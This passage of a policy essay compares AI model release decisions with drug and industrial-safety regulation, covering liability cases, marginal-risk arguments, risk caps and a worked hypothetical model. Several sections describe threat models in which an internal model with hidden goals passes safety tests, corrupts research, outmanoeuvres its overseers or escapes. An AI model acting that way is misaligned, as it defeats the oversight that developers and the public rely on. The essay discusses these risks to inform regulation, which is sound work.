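Vetting also relies on the seller controlling the model. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug that fails its trials sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will steal and use it, whereas thieves may want a model's weights very much. Thieves can also copy a model as often as they like, so it never runs out as a stolen batch of pills would. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, whose fifth level is meant to withstand the world's most capable attackers. Google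 had aligned Gemini 2.5 with the second level, and according to the article, the fifth would be prohibitively expensive for any single company. Developers may have improved their security since then. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can control access to the model as a prescriber controls access to a drug.

### What withholding leaves in place

An AI developer may well keep using a model it won't sell, whereas a drug company that shelves a dangerous pill doesn't give it to its own staff. Korzekwa's other argument against the product-safety approach is that advanced AI can do harm during development and testing, before any decision about release. This was mostly a prediction in 2023, but the Hugging Face breach, which happened during OpenAI's own tests, has since confirmed it.

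AI Frontiers adds that internal models are often months ahead of public ones and that staff increasingly use them to build the next generation, so a fault could pass from one model to its successors. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must follow safety rules even though they don't market anything to the public, and the article argues that AI developers should too.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post about the delays to Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, goes further. It argues that a developer shouldn't delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use. If a company relies on an unreleased model with hidden goals for its AI research, the model could build those goals into a more capable successor. A check just before the successor's release could come too late, because the successor might already be able to pass every safety test, outmanoeuvre the people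 who wanted to hold it back, or escape.

The post also argues that delaying release concentrates power. The longer a company keeps its best models to itself, the less the public knows about what AI can do, and the more those abilities belong to a few people in companies and government. Independent researchers would have only weaker models to study.

The post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse over weeks or months, although the effect over one to five years is unclear. It also concedes that release lets rivals use the model in their own research or copy its abilities, which it considers plausibly the biggest drawback. Its overall recommendation is tentative.

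The point about timing is convincing even if one doesn't expect an AI takeover, since a model with no long-term plans could also break out during testing. The claim about power is less certain, because a company that can't sell its best model loses revenue, though it may gain more by being the only one to use the model for research. The post also underrates limited release. It says Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, but the delay gave software maintainers a chance to repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. AI Frontiers had recommended using the gap between internal and public models in this way.

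These arguments are better reasons to regulate internal use than to abandon checks on release. Drug law offers a precedent, because the FDA can halt a trial long before a drug could be sold. Under the post's preferred approach, companies would release models nearly able to automate AI research to the public before using them for that research, the reverse of the usual order. Anthropic's 14-day wait before such use is a much smaller step.

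Another concern in the post is that liability would discourage release without affecting internal use, because internal use causes no direct harm. Internal research mostly doesn't cause direct harm. But if an internal model breaks into someone else's computers, the owner can sue, and under the model bill a company counts as a deployer even if it uses a model only internally.

### "Others sell it too"

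Withholding a model achieves little if people can get an equivalent one elsewhere. Anthropic's policy allows the company to argue that its models add little to the risk that other developers create. This kind of argument is sometimes correct, and would have been for GPT-2 once a replica was public.

Courts have been reluctant to accept industry practice as a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, following industry practice would not by itself defeat a claim either.

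Makers of the drug DES could be held liable even though many companies had sold it, but each owed only part of the damages. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken DES could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market, unless the manufacturer proved that it could not have made the pills.

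Drug regulators usually count alternatives against a new product, because it adds less benefit if good treatments already exist. An existing drug does make a generic copy easier to approve, because the original's sponsor has already shown that the drug is safe and effective, and the FDA doesn't require the generic's maker to repeat those trials. If the FDA withdraws the original for safety reasons, the copies lose their approval too.

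American law comes closest to accepting the argument in its rules for medical devices. A company can sell many devices after showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, even if nobody tested the older device thoroughly. DePuy's ASR metal hip replacement reached American patients this way. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

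Each device in a chain of comparisons may differ only slightly from the one before, but the differences add up. Suppose ten AI releases in a row each raised the total risk by 10%, and each developer compared its model only with the previous one. The risk would reach about 2.6 times its original level. The argument can also be circular if two developers each release a dangerous model because they expect the other to do so.

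A marginal-risk argument is strongest when the rival's model is already available, about as capable and just as easy to misuse. It is much weaker when the developer only expects a rival to release something. Even at its strongest, the argument doesn't show that the model is safe, just as the FDA's fear of a black market didn't show that cigarettes were safe.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Many people have nevertheless proposed approval before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that general-purpose models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices and could do just as much harm. It proposes making developers prove that a model is safe, requiring independent audits, and charging the industry fees to fund the regulator. It acknowledges that high compliance costs could favour large companies, and that a regulator might depend too heavily on the industry's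 expertise. *Certified Safe* also recommends that governments seriously consider approval, but that they take several preparatory steps before applying it to frontier models.

Sharkey favours combining regulatory approval with lawsuits. The threat of a lawsuit gives a drug company a reason to keep looking for dangers after approval, and regulators can then use what it finds. She thinks lawsuits can help uncover the dangers of AI in the same way until legislators create a regulator. This is a sensible plan for harms with identifiable victims, but a lawsuit after a catastrophe would reveal the danger too late.

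Carpenter and Ezell see the combination of compulsory testing and a veto as the essence of the FDA's approach. Companies test more thoroughly when approval depends on the results, and they have reason to behave well towards an agency that will judge their next product. This incentive should be strong for AI developers, who may want approval for several models a year.

The regulator also has to know who is developing models and whether they have done the required tests. Frontier developers are fairly easy to find as long as training takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it. Cheaper training would make them harder to find, and some might move to countries with weaker rules. But strict rules can spread. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulation was once more lenient than American regulation but became stricter over time, and many observers now consider it the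 stricter of the two.

Verifying the tests may be harder. Even the FDA has trouble making companies finish studies they promised. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. Bank regulators have much more information about the companies they oversee, but American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners.

Carpenter and Ezell concluded in 2024 that the conditions for effective approval of AI models might not exist yet but could develop. Federal drug regulation also developed gradually. It began in 1906 with powers over products already on sale, and Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a weakness in this comparison, since the worst AI disasters might leave no opportunity to learn from them.

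### Which risks the tests fit

The kind of harm matters more than a model's legal status in deciding whether these tests are useful.

| Risk | Can the developer measure it before release? | Does limiting access help? | Does withholding help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misleads customers or exceeds its instructions | Mostly, by comparing it with an older model | Very little, since honest customers face the same fault | It protects customers, but not staff or outsiders whom an internal model can reach |
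| Criminals use it for hacking | Partly, by testing it on real software | Yes, especially if software maintainers get it first | Yes, until attackers can get a similar model |
| Someone uses it to make a biological weapon | Poorly, because tests cover only some of the steps | Yes, if few people need the ability and the weights are secure | Yes, unless thieves take the weights or a similar model is available |
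| A misaligned model corrupts AI research inside the company | Poorly, because the model may behave differently in tests | Not if the research staff are the ones using it | No, and it may keep outsiders from noticing |

A regulator could judge a deceptive model much as the FDA judges a drug, since trials can show how often it deceives and an existing model provides a comparison. The restrictions on dangerous drugs are a better precedent for models that can hack, because the people who most need that ability are fairly easy to identify.

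For the risk of biological weapons, a regulator can still require the developer to prove its case, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of harm to weigh against the benefits, so the regulator has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. If the danger comes from research inside the company, there is no sale to forbid, and governments would need rules closer to those for pathogen laboratories, which restrict the work itself.

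## The tests applied to one hypothetical model

Suppose a developer has finished a model that nobody knows how to make safer. All the figures here are invented. If the developer releases the model to the public, people who use it in medicine will save 2,000 lives a year, but there will be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses it to cause a disaster that kills a million people. If the developer releases it only to vetted users, they will save fewer lives, but the disaster will be much less likely.

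| | Public release | Vetted users only |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved each year | 2,000 | 800 |
| Yearly chance of the disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths each year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Lives saved minus expected deaths | 1,000 | 790 |

Expected deaths are the chance of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. An expected-value test allows a release if it would save more lives than its expected deaths, so public release and vetted release both pass. A threshold rule that caps the chance of the disaster at 1 in 10,000 a year (a frequency cap) allows only vetted release.

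Someone who wanted only the best expected result would choose public release, which is better by 210 lives a year but would make the disaster a hundred times as likely.

### Where to set the cap

Risk acceptance criteria are the conditions under which a company or regulator will accept a risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, review the criteria that other industries use. Many set two limits on risk. If the risk is above the upper limit, the activity may not go ahead. If it is between the two, the operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If it is below the lower limit, the operator doesn't have to add any more.

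Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applied this approach to chemical plants in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn. It put the lower limit for accidents with many deaths at about a hundredth of the upper one. It valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and noted a suggestion that operators should pay up to ten times the value of the benefit. If 1 in 10,000 is the upper limit for the invented model, the risk from vetted release falls between the two limits. A new filter that halved the chance of the disaster would prevent an expected five deaths a year, a benefit worth about £8 million, so the developer might have to spend up to £80 million a year on it.

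A cap of 1 in 10,000 is lenient by the standards of these industries. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. British guidance on chemical plants lowers that limit in proportion to the number of deaths, which gives 1 in 100 million a year for a million deaths. A Dutch nuclear rule quoted by Koessler and colleagues lowers it in proportion to the square of the number, which gives 1 in a quadrillion. These figures are only extrapolations, since neither regulator had disasters of this size in mind. But the risk from vetted release would be a thousand times even the British limit.

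Koessler and colleagues want whoever sets a cap to consider the activity's benefits when setting it. This partly answers the complaint that caps ignore benefits, since a society could accept a higher cap for medical AI than for a toy. They would prefer regulators to set the cap, because the companies don't bear most of the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it.

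For now, though, Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a release decision to rest on a cap alone. They recommend using the cap mainly to choose capability thresholds, which developers can test models against. For example, a regulator might work out how much help with making a weapon would push the chance of disaster above 1 in 10,000, and require stronger safeguards for any model that gave that much help.

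### The case for a cap when harm is irreversible

At 2,000 lives a year, the model would take 500 years to save as many people as one disaster would kill. If a drug harms more patients than expected, its regulator can notice and withdraw it while most patients are still unharmed. With this model, the first clear sign that the estimate was too low might be the disaster itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is greater or harder to reverse.

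The best objection is that the people who would have been saved without a cap can't be brought back either. Choosing vetted release over public release means 1,200 more deaths a year. The HSE guidance also favors counting expected deaths over giving large accidents extra weight, because research had cast doubt on the extra weight. If everyone trusted the figure of 1 in 1,000, it would be hard to explain to the families of those 1,200 people why a million deaths in one disaster should count for more than a million separate deaths.

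The main reason for a cap is therefore that estimates can be mistaken. The case for one also gets stronger as the disaster gets larger, because a society can recover from losing a million people but not from losing everybody. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that in an ordinary risk assessment, even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe makes the severity look infinite. An expected-value test would then reject every model with any such chance, while a cap would still allow some of them.

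### When nobody knows the probability

Suppose experts can't tell whether the yearly chance of disaster from public release is 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, and consider all three equally likely. The expected deaths are then the average of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, which is 3,700. Public release now fails the expected-value test, although the middle estimate hasn't changed. The highest estimate accounts for 90% of the expected deaths. If experts were unsure only between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, a one-in-nine chance of the higher figure would cancel the benefit.

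Vetted release does much better. If its risk estimate could also be ten times too high or too low, expected deaths would average 37, far below the 800 lives saved. Even the highest estimate, 1 in 10,000, would reach the cap without exceeding it.

Experience after public release would reveal little about the risk. A year without a disaster would reduce the expected deaths only from 3,700 to about 3,680, because most years would pass safely under all three estimates. The figure would fall below 2,000 only after more than a century of safe years.

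Test results may also give only an upper limit on the danger. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examined claims that a particle collider in New York State could not destroy the Earth. One group of physicists had calculated that the chance over ten years was below 1 in 50 million, and called that safe. Kent replied that this limit allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. There were also good theoretical reasons to think the disaster impossible, so the true risk may have been zero, but the calculation alone didn't show that. Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable limit before such experiments, and wanted experts with no stake in them to join the debate.

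Developers can learn more by dividing the disaster into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends estimating how likely each step would be without AI, based on past attacks and other records, and then how likely it would be with AI. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving the steps to different assessors, which makes it harder for anyone to bias the overall estimate towards the answer the company wants. The step-by-step method works poorly for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because there are no past cases to start from.

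### When rivals already sell similar models

Suppose other developers' models already save 1,900 of the 2,000 lives and cause 800 of the 1,000 expected deaths. Releasing this one then adds 100 lives saved and 200 expected deaths, so it does more harm than good. A developer that subtracts the deaths other models already cause must also subtract the lives they already save. Otherwise it would compare all 2,000 lives with only the added 200 deaths and reach the opposite conclusion.

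This mistake is easy to make because companies increasingly focus on marginal risk, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes. The added chance of disaster in the example is 1 in 5,000 a year, which still exceeds the cap. But if ten developers each added just under 1 in 10,000, all ten would pass and the total would be close to 1 in 1,000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that comparisons with a shifting baseline can hide such an increase. A regulator could avoid the problem by setting one cap for the whole industry and dividing it among developers.

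The added risk depends on who could get a similar model elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes well-equipped attackers, who can steal a model or find another, from casual criminals, who mostly can't. In the paper's illustrative figures, a well-equipped attacker needs a little over a year on average to get a substitute and has a 61% chance of getting one within a year. Public release therefore gives such attackers much less than it gives a casual criminal with no other source.

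Vetted release helps defenders only if they finish their repairs before attackers get a substitute. With Commey's main figures, a typical defender given a year's head start has about a 70% chance of doing so. If defenders are slow and attackers fast, the chance may be only 11%. Each release policy Commey compares is best under some assumptions, and irreversible losses may change the ranking.

### Verdicts under the legal and medical tests

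Comment k protects an unavoidably unsafe product only if its benefit clearly outweighs its risk. On the best estimate, public release saves two people for each expected death, and a judge might or might not consider that clear enough. With the three estimates, expected deaths exceed the lives saved, so public release fails the test. The judge would also ask whether a less risky alternative served the same purpose. Vetted release has a hundredth of the risk, but it serves the same purpose only if the model is meant to help medical experts rather than everyone who might save a life with it.

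If a court applied section 6(c)'s "any class of patients" test to the model, the vetted users would count as such a class. The model would therefore pass even if it were released to the public and the chance of disaster were 1 in 100, because who else gets the product doesn't affect the result. The test is nearly useless for a model that endangers bystanders.

A drug regulator might approve public release if the developer could prove that the chance was 1 in 1,000. The regulator would refuse if the evidence couldn't rule out a chance of 1 in 100. It could approve vetted release on weaker evidence about the model, but the developer would have to show that the vetting worked.

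Under REMS, the FDA can impose its strictest controls only on drugs it would otherwise keep off the market. If a regulator with the same powers found public release of the model acceptable on the best estimate, it could not require vetting, even though vetting would prevent 99% of the expected deaths. An AI regulator would be better off without that restriction.

| Test | Public release, best estimate | Public release, three estimates | Vetted users only |
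|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Cap of 1 in 10,000 a year | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Comment k | Unclear | Fail | Probably pass |
| Suits any class of users | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Drug approval | Pass, if the developer can prove the estimate | Fail | Pass, if the developer can prove that vetting works |
| REMS-like restrictions | Regulator can't require vetting | Regulator can require vetting | Pass, with the same proof |

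Public release is harder to justify if rivals already sell similar models. A drug regulator would treat those models as existing treatments and find that the new one added more deaths than it prevented. Under comment k, a judge might see the rival models as a less risky way to get nearly the same benefit. Public release would still suit some class of users if an identifiable group accounted for the 100 extra lives saved.

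### Questions for a decision-maker

A developer or regulator could take the questions in this order:

1. Does nobody know how to fix the fault, or has the developer just not finished the work? If the work is unfinished, the developer should wait.
2. What forms of release are possible, and what would people use if the model stayed off the market?
3. Whom could the model harm, did they choose the risk, and could anyone undo the harm or recall the model?
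4. How far apart are the credible estimates of the risk, and did people with no stake in the release produce any of them?
5. Does the highest credible estimate exceed a cap that someone set before seeing the results? If it does, the developer should not release the model in that form.
6. Compared with the same baseline, are the added benefits greater than the added expected harm?
7. If public release fails, would a narrower release pass the same tests?
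8. If the developer goes ahead, what evidence would make it restrict or withdraw the model?
9. If the developer or regulator refuses, what evidence would reverse the decision, and who would judge it? In the example, ruling out the estimate of 1 in 100 would reduce the expected deaths from public release to 550. The model would then pass the expected-value test but still fail the cap. To meet the cap, someone would have to show that the chance was no higher than 1 in 10,000, perhaps because of a new safeguard. A vaccine that kept the death toll far below a million could also justify a new decision. A rival's release would not be enough, because it would reduce the benefit of this model as well as the added risk.
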